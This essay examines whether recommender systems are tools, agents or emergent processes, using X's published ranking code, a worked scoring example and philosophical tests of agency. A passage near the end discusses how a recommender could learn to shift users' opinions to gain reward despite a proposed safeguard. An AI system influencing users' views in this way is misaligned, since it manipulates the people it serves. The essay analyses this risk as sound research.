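# Recommender systems as tools, agents or emergent social processes

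## How a recommender system works, and what the three descriptions claim

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommenders pick the next song on a streaming service, the products on a shop's front page and the posts in a social media feed, the ordered stream of items that a platform shows a user. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, which matters most for things a person would not know to look for. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that readers cannot find all their news by searching, because they do not yet know what has happened. Today's systems grew out of the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across many people's choices ("people who liked this also liked that").

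Engineers, scholars and courts disagree about what a recommender is. In one description, it is a tool of the company that runs it. In another, it is an agent, a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. In the third, what people see results from a social process that nobody directs, and the software is only one part of that process. All three describe the same machinery, so this section first explains how it works.

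### From a large stock of items to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has made unusually detailed information about its recommender system public. The company published ranking code in 2023 and a rebuilt system in January 2026. In August 2026 it added the settings that determine how much each signal counts, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* and found an engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use. Engagement here means recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time.

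A recommender system first gathers candidates, because no platform can examine every item closely each time someone opens the app. Business Today's *Decoding X’s algorithm* reports that X's first cut narrows more than 100 million posts to about 1,500. In its code documentation, X (2026) lists two main sources. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches the whole platform for posts similar to the user's interests. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the service retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or containing muted words.

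Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It takes in the user's recent history and the post, and outputs a probability for each thing the user might do: like the post, reply, repost it, pause over it, follow its author, or mute, block or report. X's engineers built the network so that a post's probabilities do not depend on which other candidates are in the pool.

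A list of probabilities is not yet an order. To get one, the service multiplies each probability by a weight, the number that sets how much that kind of response counts, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Suppose there are two candidate posts, X and Y (the letters are unrelated to the platform's name), and users can respond only by liking or replying.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a like weighs 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both weigh 1 |
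|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post X | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 |
| Post Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |

X ranks first when a reply and a like have equal weight, and Y ranks first when a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both columns. Y's predicted chance of a reply is 0.03 higher than X's and its predicted chance of a like is 0.05 lower, so Y overtakes X once a reply counts more than five thirds as much as a like.

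Ten to one is a realistic ratio. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code with an AI's help, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the same release, gives the same forty-to-one ratio between copying a link and liking. A report to the moderators has a weight of −234. JOPR explains that this weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, and that the formula doesn't count past reports or likes. Some people misread it, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that only a very large weight makes them noticeably affect the score. With these weights, post Y would score 0.275 and post X 0.15. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the user reports Y would lower its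 score to 0.041.

After the sum, further rules rearrange the list. In the August code, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor at 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. If Y is the second post in the batch from an author the user does not follow, its score falls from 0.55 to 0.55 × 0.625 × 0.75, or about 0.26, and X moves above it. Another rule can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around the fifteenth slot. Others thin out similar posts, or move posts so that advertisements sit beside suitable material. The service selects 50 posts and shows 35, because a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts will remove some of the 50.

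### The parties and the feedback loop

The operator is the company or body that runs the recommender and sets its objective, meaning the measurable quantity that it builds or trains the system to increase. The user sees the feed, and creators are the people and organisations whose items the feed may show. On many platforms, advertisers provide the funding. Poole and Mackworth explain in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that where advertisers pay by the click, the operator's profit depends on how well it targets advertisements and how long it keeps people on the platform. However, Stray and colleagues note that one system often picks the advertisements and another the ordinary content, each with its own objective.

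The interests of these parties overlap only in part. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) give the example of a music service that earns more by favouring popular artists, which hurts little-known artists who need an audience. They also include people who are affected indirectly, such as a songwriter who collects royalties on someone else's recording, or the owner of a concert hall where a recommended band might play. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi observe that a dating site user who meets the perfect match will probably leave, so the best recommendation for the user may be worth less to the operator.

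A feedback loop connects the parties over time, because recommendations change behaviour and the changed behaviour trains later recommendations. A user opens the app, likes two posts and scrolls past the rest. The record of that visit joins the user's history and changes the next predictions for that person. X's system uses the last 128 posts a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The service can also pool the record with everyone else's to train the next version of the model. Creators see which of their posts spread and may make more like them. A post that the service never shows gets no responses, which is one reason for a rule that occasionally boosts a post from an unknown account.

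Because of the feedback loop, nobody can tell what effect a setting will have from the code alone. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this didn't necessarily mean two to four times the audience. A higher place in the feed brings more responses, which affect later rankings, so the final gain could be less than twofold or more than fourfold depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

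The loop does not require foresight in the software. Most deployed recommenders are what Stray and colleagues call "myopic". They predict the user's immediate response to the next batch of items and rank the items on that prediction alone. Some operators have added reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of its actions, often summed over many steps.

### Four things that "the algorithm" can name

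When people argue about what "the algorithm" does, they may have any of four things in mind.

The narrowest is the trained model, the network that turns a user's history and a post into probabilities. It learns its ranking behaviour from data on how people responded in the past; nobody writes that behaviour line by line. Narayanan adds that two models trained on the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two trained by the same method on different data. A single page may also depend on several models. Netflix engineers, quoted by Poole and Mackworth, explain that Netflix uses different kinds for different rows of its homepage.

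Engineers often use *the algorithm* to mean the whole ranking service: candidate sources, filters, models, weights and the rules applied afterwards. Twitter's staff gave their 2023 repository that name and used the phrase for a set of services and jobs, several with their own models. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, also meant the service when he described the August release as code that "pulls posts and ranks them for any given user and assembles the feed". Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces his remarks. The weights are part of the service, not the model. In 2023 Twitter stored them apart from the rest of the code because its engineers adjusted them so often.

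A complaint that "the algorithm" buries some kinds of post may be about the company, whose staff choose the weights and decide whether paying subscribers get a boost and what the business sells. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson compares feeds to vehicles built for different purposes and traces feed designers' choices to the business model.

In its widest sense, "recommender system" means the service and its users, including creators. Popularity, fashions and quarrels are features of this larger system, and the code alone would have none of them. Milano and colleagues come close to this usage when they write that recommenders give rise to "institutional environments" in which people exchange information.

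Milano and colleagues also borrow the idea of a level of abstraction from computer science, which helps to keep these meanings apart. A level of abstraction is a way of looking at a system that includes some features and leaves out others. A buyer, an architect and a plumber, for example, each attend to different things in the same house. One level is better than another for some purposes, but a claim that holds at one level may not hold at another.

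Several common disagreements are of this sort. An engineer says the algorithm doesn't favour posts that draw replies, because it only estimates probabilities. A critic answers that it must, since those posts keep landing on top. They can both be right. In the worked example, the model gave the same probabilities under both sets of weights, but the service reversed the order of the posts when the weight on replies changed. Suppose creators then notice how well posts with many replies do and begin to write more provocative ones. The company's spokesman says that nobody decided to fill the feed with provocation. That may be true of the service and its users taken together, but somebody at the company did decide how much a reply should count.

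Whether X has made its algorithm public depends on what counts as the algorithm. The company has released much of the ranking service, but it held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard. A code release also could not include users' behaviour.

Two people can agree that they are talking about the ranking service and still disagree about whether sorting posts by a score counts as pursuing a goal.

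### The three descriptions and their jobs

Under the tool description, a recommender is an artefact whose purposes come from the people who use or deploy it. The operator chooses the objective and the weights, and the software applies them. If the feed is surprising, someone chose a setting badly or didn't understand the software well enough. The description fits most easily when the recommender is taken to be the model or the ranking service, and the company is a separate party that operates it. People can still disagree about whose tool a feed is, because users also open the app for their own purposes.

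According to the agent description, the system itself chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its actions are showing items to users, and the goal is usually some form of engagement. Ranking posts by a score may be enough to count as agency on a loose definition. Stricter definitions add conditions, for instance that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The candidate for agency is generally the ranking service, or the model if it was trained with reinforcement learning.

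The third description treats what appears in feeds as an emergent process, a pattern that arises from the interaction of many parts but that none of them aims at or controls. Users respond, creators adapt, the operator adjusts the weights, and retraining incorporates the results. This description nearly always covers the service and its users together. Proponents of a related view also consider the two together, but conclude that they form one goal-directed system. They build on the idea of a social machine, in which people linked by an infrastructure carry out some of the component tasks.

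People use these descriptions to explain a recommender system's behaviour, to control it, and to assign responsibility when a feed does harm. An explanation should cover why a user's feed filled up with arguments last month and what it will hold next month. For control, an operator, a regulator or a user needs to know which change would make a difference, whether to a weight, to the training or to the habits of creators. A description can be useful for one of these purposes and of little use for another. An engineer who thinks of the ranking service as "going after replies" may forecast its output very accurately, but the forecast doesn't settle whether the engineer, the company or the people who wrote the replies should answer for the result.

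## The case for calling a recommender a tool

A tool is an artefact whose ends come from the people who use or deploy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artefact as something people make intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Wood shavings don't qualify because nobody carves to produce them, and a stick that someone picks up to throw for a dog doesn't qualify because nobody has modified it. Some philosophers extend the term to software, and a ranking service is a good candidate because engineers wrote it and a company runs it to do a job.

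Under this definition, a tool can act without waiting for commands, and its owner need not understand how it works. A tool also need not be neutral, in the sense of serving every end equally well and having no effect on which ends people pursue. A feed is also a medium, meaning something that carries content from one person to another, because creators reach their audiences through it. But unlike a medium such as a telephone line, it ranks what it carries by how likely people are to respond.

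Infrastructure is harder to separate from tools. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), a study of a shared information system for biologists, lists eight marks of infrastructure. For example, infrastructure sits inside other arrangements, newcomers learn it as part of joining a group, and people notice it mainly when it breaks. Whether something is infrastructure also depends on who is dealing with it. A cook takes the water supply for granted, while a plumber works on it. Star and Ruhleder adopt a similar view of tools from the psychologist Yrjö Engeström, that a thing becomes a tool when someone uses it in a particular activity. A feed could then be infrastructure for a band that relies on it to reach listeners, and a tool for the company that adjusts it to sell subscriptions.

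### The argument and its premises

The case for the tool description has three premises:

1. People set the recommender's objective.
2. The recommender has no ends of its own.
3. People can change it or switch it off.

The conclusion that a recommender is a tool depends mostly on the claim that it has no purposes of its own. Employees also work towards objectives that somebody else set, and their employer can change or end the work, but they aren't tools because they have purposes of their own.

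**People set the objective.** The objective is a measurable quantity, which may differ from what they wanted. In *Captivating algorithms* (2018), the anthropologist Nick Seaver describes how this happened at Netflix. The company wanted customers to like what they watched. It used to judge its recommender by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual customer ratings. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut this error by 10%. It never put the winning algorithm into service, because the algorithm was unwieldy and Netflix was moving from posting DVDs to streaming video, where it could record what people watched and for how long.

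Researchers had also begun to doubt the old measure, error in predicting ratings. People rated the same item differently at different times, and past a certain point lower error didn't go with higher user satisfaction. Netflix's engineers wrote that they now cared about members' enjoyment, which they measured by time spent watching and by how long members kept paying. The second measure is also imperfect, since some members keep paying only because they forget to cancel.

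A recommender with a poor measure is still the operator's tool, just as a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy is still the cook's. But the premise is true only of the objective that staff actually put into the system. An operator who says "we built it to satisfy people" is describing a hope, and the system will rank items by its measure even where that differs from what satisfies people.

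Training complicates the premise further, since the model learns its behaviour from data. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but in her view they are still behind what it does, because it learns in the way its designer made it learn. Their ignorance means they are taking a risk with other people's computers.

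**The recommender has no ends of its own.** Johnson's article also contains a detailed defence of this premise. She starts from a traditional account of action, which has five conditions:

- The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
- The agent does something outwardly.
- The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
- The behaviour has an effect on the world.
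- The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. A ranking service has internal states that cause it to put a post on a screen, and the post can upset the person who reads it. Johnson denies that computers have mental states. Even if their states were called mental, she argues, computers would lack the intending to act that comes from an agent's freedom. Two people may have the same beliefs and desires about a third person and a gun within reach, yet only one forms an intention to act and picks up the gun.

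Johnson's argument is weakest on freedom. She concedes that freedom is somewhat mysterious in humans. To the suggestion that unpredictable neural networks might have it, she replies that we cannot know whether their unpredictability is of the relevant kind. That is a reason not to call computers moral agents, but a weaker reason for her further conclusion that they can never become moral agents.

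Her account is also compatible with a recommender having goals in a weaker sense. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a reader's comment, defines a tool as something whose goal someone else has set. It then asks what differs in the machine between a tool ordered to reach a goal and an agent programmed with the same goal. The code could be identical. Saying that a recommender has no ends "of its own" may therefore only mean that its goal came from someone else. Someone who defines agency as the pursuit of a goal, whatever its source, can accept that and still call the recommender an agent.

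**People can change it or switch it off.** Operators can do both. Users can close the app, but they have much less power to change what it shows them. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposes a measure called "barrier-to-exit", which estimates how much effort a user must make before the system detects that their preferences have changed. For example, someone who has given up drinking may have to skip a lot of cocktail videos. On X, an old interest stays in the history that the model uses until new engagements push it out.

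A thing can also be a tool when nobody can switch it off, though an off switch matters a great deal for safety. Johnson gives the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The soldiers who laid it are long gone, and it explodes without anyone operating it. She still denies that it acts autonomously, because people designed it to explode under pressure and other people put it in that field.

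None of this applies to the service and its users taken together. Nobody sets an objective for the millions of users and creators, who have goals of their own.

### Whose tool is it?

Recommenders began as tools for users. Seaver writes that researchers in the mid-1990s built them to help people cope with growing catalogues of films, music and message-board posts. Sag (2024), reviewing Seaver's later book *Computing Taste*, adds that "too much music" was also a convenient justification for systems that did more than assist, and that talk of capture soon replaced talk of overload because of commercial pressure.

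Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that people with limited time and attention may choose more in line with their own goals when a recommender filters out irrelevant options. They also note that recommenders are central to many companies' revenue, and that critics suspect these systems of steering people towards the goals of third parties.

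A single page can be a tool for both its users and the company that runs it. *Recommender Systems*, by Genovesi, Kaesling and Robbins, uses the example of a website for holiday accommodation. The site helps travellers find rooms and hosts find guests, and the platform's business depends on both. People are more likely to choose items near the top of a list, regardless of relevance, which is called position bias. If the platform moves a flat that pays it a higher commission from fifth place to first, more people will book it, including some who would have preferred the flat it displaced. These travellers have still used the site as a tool to find a room, but the company has adjusted that tool for its own benefit.

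Seaver saw the same tension during fieldwork with developers of music recommenders in the United States between 2011 and 2016. "Mike", the chief scientist of a personalised radio company Seaver calls Willow, said his job was to make sure the music was good. He also said he wanted to get new listeners "hooked". The company knew nothing yet about their tastes, so it played them hits. Developers often told Seaver that they wanted to help users, while business staff wanted to capture them. Treating continued use as evidence of satisfaction let both groups work towards the same metric.

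A recommender's measure of success stops serving both the company and its users when their interests diverge. If a music company measures the length of each session, a listener who skips through songs for an hour without settling on any counts as a greater success than one who finds the right album in two minutes, plays it and leaves.

Rakova and Chowdhury tried to determine whose tool a recommender is by working out who supervises whom. They used a model from the engineering of aircraft and industrial plants, in which a human supervisor instructs a computer, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. They found that the model fits equally well with either the user or the recommender as supervisor, because each responds to the other through recommendations and clicks.

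A better test is who can change what when the interests of users and the operator conflict. Users choose what to click and whom to follow. The operator chooses how much weight a click gets and can change this without asking them. Most commercial feeds are therefore the operator's tool first, and the user's tool on the operator's terms. A service that let users choose the weights would give them more control.

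### Why a tool need not be neutral

Johnson holds that computer systems are moral entities, although they are not moral agents. Her position does not support the suggestion, sometimes made by calling a feed "just a tool", that any harm must come from the people who use it. A designer makes a system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and it stays ready to do so when the designer is no longer present. Search engine results, for example, depend on the user's purpose in entering the query, the designer's decisions, and how the system works. Johnson thinks moral evaluation should cover all three, and calls computers "far from neutral". Brey (2014) allows for a similar view with the term "moral factor", which applies to any part of a social or material network that has moral implications, whether or not it is a moral agent.

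The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people can judge machines for the forms of power and authority they embody as well as for their efficiency. He thought some designs settle a dispute within a community, even if nobody planned it. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California, which was so expensive that it suited only large farms. Its spread drove out small growers and put many farmworkers out of work, though Winner didn't think this was a plot. He also made the stronger claim that some technologies practically require a particular political arrangement, such as a strict chain of command for the atomic bomb.

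"Do Artifacts Have Politics?" distinguishes technologies whose design favours some groups over others, such as the tomato harvester, from technologies that require a particular form of authority, such as the atomic bomb. Recommenders fit the first category better. A high weight on replies favours creators whose posts people answer over those whose posts people read without replying, whatever the engineers intended. But ranking posts doesn't require a single company to choose the weights for everyone.

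Seaver compares recommenders to traps. He draws on Otis Mason, a Smithsonian curator who in 1900 defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". A good trap is built around what the hunter knows about the animal's habits and tastes. It works while the hunter is elsewhere, but only if the animal takes the bait. In Seaver's account, the makers of recommenders likewise study records of what people do and design systems to get them to do more of it. Since the user has to cooperate, Seaver thinks it is a mistake to insist that every technique must be either persuasion or force.

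A trap is the trapper's tool, even if the bait is good to eat. The comparison explains how a feed can please users and still serve somebody else. It is limited as evidence, because Seaver's fieldwork shows how developers of music recommenders talked about their work a decade or more ago and doesn't measure what the recommenders did to listeners. Seaver also doesn't treat capture as simply bad. He writes that traps can become environments that people live in, and he suggests turning them to better ends.

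### Presenting options and acting on them

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents differently in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and lets the driver ask for another. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a set of data, D. A tool then shows a person the result, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well, whereas an agent carries out A. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all software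 at the time. He also listed Google Search as a tool.

Whether a feed is a tool or an agent depends on what counts as the action. With Maps, the action is driving along a route, and the driver does that. A feed's action is showing a post, and the service does this without first reporting its results to anyone. To be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, a feed would have to show users the top candidate posts along with its predictions, for example that they will probably reply to one post and may well report another.

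Karnofsky trusted Google Maps partly because there was no reason for it to trick anyone. As he described it, the score Maps gives a route doesn't depend on whether the driver will take it. A feed scores an item by predicting how the user will respond, so a misleading headline ranks higher if people tend to click on it, even though no one at the company meant to mislead them. His tool also treats its data as fixed, whereas a feed's data keeps changing as users respond to what it recommends.

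A defender of feeds can answer that a post on a screen is only an option, because the user can scroll past it. This answer is more convincing for some products than for others.

A search box comes closest to Maps. Users type what they want and can check the results against it, which they can't do with a feed that appears without a query. The operator still decides the order of the results, and because of position bias, that order influences what users choose. This may be why the European Union's legal definition of a recommender system, which Genovesi and colleagues summarise, includes the ordering of search results.

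A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It predicts nothing and compares no outcomes, so it doesn't perform Karnofsky's calculation of the best action. Users can understand the rule and change the result by following or unfollowing people. It is the easiest of these products to call a tool, though the EU definition still covers it because it determines the order of what people see. It still favours accounts that post often and those that post when their followers are awake.

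Whether a page of suggestions, such as a video service's home screen, counts as the work of a tool depends on which action is considered. The service chooses which twenty films to show, but leaves the choice of film to the viewer. Viewers don't get most of the report that Karnofsky described. They don't see the scores or the films that just missed the page, and they may have no setting to adjust if they dislike the selection. One commenter on his original essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, worried about people who follow a tool's complicated plans without understanding them. Choosing a film matters far less, but viewers can likewise choose freely from a list without being able to judge how the service made it.

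Autoplay takes the remaining step and starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. In the same discussion, a systems administrator called this progression natural in automation. Once a program answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. Viewers may want that. Someone who puts on Willow's endless radio while cooking has asked the service to keep choosing. Autoplay also makes watch time a worse measure of what people like, since a video playing to a sleeping viewer can add as many minutes as one somebody chose.

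Autoplay is an agent by Karnofsky's test, because it carries out the action it has selected. It is still the operator's tool by the definition at the start of this section, just as a robot vacuum cleaner is its owner's tool. The two classifications are compatible because Karnofsky's test depends on who carries out the action, while the definition depends on where the goals come from.

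## What would make a recommender an agent

Autoplay carries out the action it selects, but so does a thermostat, which switches off the boiler once the room is warm. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several definitions of agency, some of them much stricter than this. Four simple systems help to show how the definitions differ:

- A most-popular list counts the clicks each film got last week and shows everyone the films in that order.
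- A fixed collaborative filter recommends films that people with similar histories liked. Engineers worked out the similarities once, from past records, and the filter never updates them.
- A bandit learns from clicks as it goes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to divide the coins between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far, and the software divides its recommendations in the same way.
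- A reinforcement learner, whose reward adds up over many steps, can give up a click now for a longer session later.

### Perceiving, acting and being predictable

The least demanding definition comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Under this definition, an agent is anything that people can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. All four systems qualify, since they take in records of what people did and display films on a screen.

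Russell and Norvig's textbook treats a goal as a performance measure, which scores what happens in the environment. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and what its designer built in. It doesn't have to calculate that score. For example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If each clean square earns a point at every step, no other program has a higher expected score. A most-popular list can be rational in the same way, because the film most people clicked is a sensible guess when a service knows nothing about a visitor.

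Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They also say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts. The fixed filter has little autonomy in this sense, like the dung beetle in their chapter, which goes through the motions of plugging its nest after someone has taken away the ball of dung.

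Some philosophers count a thing as an agent if it is useful to treat it as one. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one assumes it is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in many cases from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. One of his examples is a chess computer that declines to take a knight because it "knows" that it would later lose a rook.

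The intentional stance adds nothing to predicting the most-popular list. Anyone can predict the list by sorting the counts, and someone who assumes it "wants clicks" will predict it worse, because a system that wanted clicks would stop showing a film to a person who had scrolled past it twenty times. The stance's value is less clear for the fixed filter. Nobody can follow thousands of stored similarities by hand, so "it thinks she likes westerns" is a useful shortcut, but it will mislead once the public's tastes have changed. The shortcut keeps working for the bandit, which drops films that stop getting clicks, as a system that wanted clicks would. Predicting the reinforcement learner this way requires attributing a longer-term desire to it, such as a desire for long sessions.

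Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett as counting computers as intentional systems if people can predict their behaviour "most efficiently" from the intentional stance. By this standard, whether a recommender is an agent depends partly on who is predicting its behaviour. An engineer who can run the code on a spare computer needs the stance less than a user does.

### Changing what the actions do

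Behaviour can also look purposeful by accident. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) exclude such cases in *Discovering Agents* by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm passes this test if it would change its prices on learning that customers had become more sensitive to them. The rock fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

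Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. The mouse is an agent because its policy changed in response to the new consequences of its actions.

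Kenton and colleagues add a check in which the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the position of the cheese, because its choice no longer makes any difference.

The most-popular list is a harder case than the rock because it responds to people. Suppose it ranks two films, and film A draws 900 clicks a week and film B draws 600, regardless of their position. The list puts A first. If tastes change and B draws more clicks than A, the list puts B first. The output has changed, but the rule is still "sort by last week's clicks".

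Applying the causal test requires changing the effect of the list's action. For example, the company could place a banner over the top slot, so that any film there loses 90% of its clicks.

| Week | Top slot, under the banner | Second slot | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 90 | B: 600 | 690 |
| 2 | B: 60 | A: 900 | 960 |
| 3 | A: 90 | B: 600 | 690 |

B got more clicks in week 1, so it moves to the top of the list in week 2. A then gets more clicks and returns to the top in week 3. The films keep swapping places every week, and the page averages 825 clicks a week. A system pursuing clicks would leave B under the banner and get 960 every week. The list fails the test because its policy of ranking films by the previous week's clicks never changes, even though the order does.

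The list changes its order each week in response to clicks, but it doesn't choose an order to get them. The check with the cut link shows this, even if we count the weekly order as the list's policy. If nobody saw the list any more and people found films by searching, it would still re-sort itself as films rose and fell in popularity, although its order would no longer affect anything.

The fixed filter fails too, because its stored similarities stay the same whatever the banner does. A bandit choosing between the two orders would try both, find that one brings 960 clicks and the other 690, and mostly use the first. It passes the test as long as it keeps learning. The reinforcement learner also passes while it is learning, but its policy will generally fail once engineers stop the training and deploy it.

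Whether a system is an agent can depend on whether the process that produced it counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater that is altered to cool the room. The existing thermostat behaves as it did before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Likewise, a frozen policy isn't an agent by this test, but the training process that produced it is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues think that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the creation process, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

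Even the most-popular list can pass if its developers count as part of the system. They would notice that weekly clicks had fallen from 1,500 and would move the banner or rewrite the rule. But then people are doing the adapting, which supports the tool description at least as well as the agent description. A collaborative filter that software retrains every night comes closer to being an agent without human help. If its data include the slot each film occupied, the new model can learn that films get fewer clicks in the top slot, and the ranking can adapt much as the bandit does. Without that information, the model may treat the banner's effect as a change in taste, as the list did.

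Kenton and colleagues also use their test to examine a proposed safety measure. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how the model is made. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and therefore what the recommender learns to show. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on opinions, which the proposal was meant to prevent. Kenton and colleagues show that this could happen, but not that it happens in deployed recommenders.

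### Acting for reasons

The most demanding definitions require an agent to act for reasons, which philosophers usually understand as beliefs and desires that cause behaviour. Johnson's argument that computers lack an "intending to act" belongs to this tradition.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung discusses the philosopher Patrick Butlin's claim that some reinforcement learners already act for reasons. A model-free learner stores how well each action has tended to turn out in each situation, so its behaviour is much like habit. A model-based learner chooses by representing what each action would lead to and how valuable that result would be. Butlin argues that a model-based learner acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals.

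Dung thinks this shows only a high level of goal-directedness. For intentional agency, he looks for beliefs that the system can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and for an ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He considers these sufficient but leaves open whether something could act for reasons without them. He also assumes that consciousness isn't required, which he admits is controversial.

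The bandit works by something like habit. A model-based recommender might instead choose a documentary tonight because it represents that the documentary will probably bring the viewer back tomorrow. That would meet Butlin's standard for agency, but Dung's also requires that the system be able to consider whether bringing the viewer back was a good reason.

| | Perceives and acts | Usefully predicted by beliefs and desires | Passes the causal test alone | Passes with its design or training included | Acts for reasons |
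|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-popular list | Yes | No | No | Yes, through its developers | No |
| Fixed collaborative filter | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, through its developers | No |
| Bandit | Yes | Yes | Yes, while learning | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learner | Yes | Yes | While learning, but generally not once frozen | Yes | Only on Butlin's account, and if model-based |

### Agency and the frame of reference

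Several entries in the table depend on what counts as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They use four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires the observer to make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

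A feed's boundary could enclose the trained model, the ranking service, or the service and the engineers who retrain it. Whether the feed is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, since it refreshes only after a user opens the app. Goals are harder to establish, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly achieves the goal of doing so, and the most-popular list perfectly achieves the goal of sorting films by last week's clicks. Observers need a further criterion, such as Dennett's usefulness, to rule out such goals. A frozen policy responds differently to different inputs but always responds to the same input in the same way, so whether it counts as adaptive depends on the standard.

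Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on which variables the investigator includes. If a causal diagram of a feed includes clicks but leaves out revenue, the test may identify clicks as the goal. If revenue is added, the test may show that clicks are only a means, because the company would stop pursuing them if they no longer brought in money.

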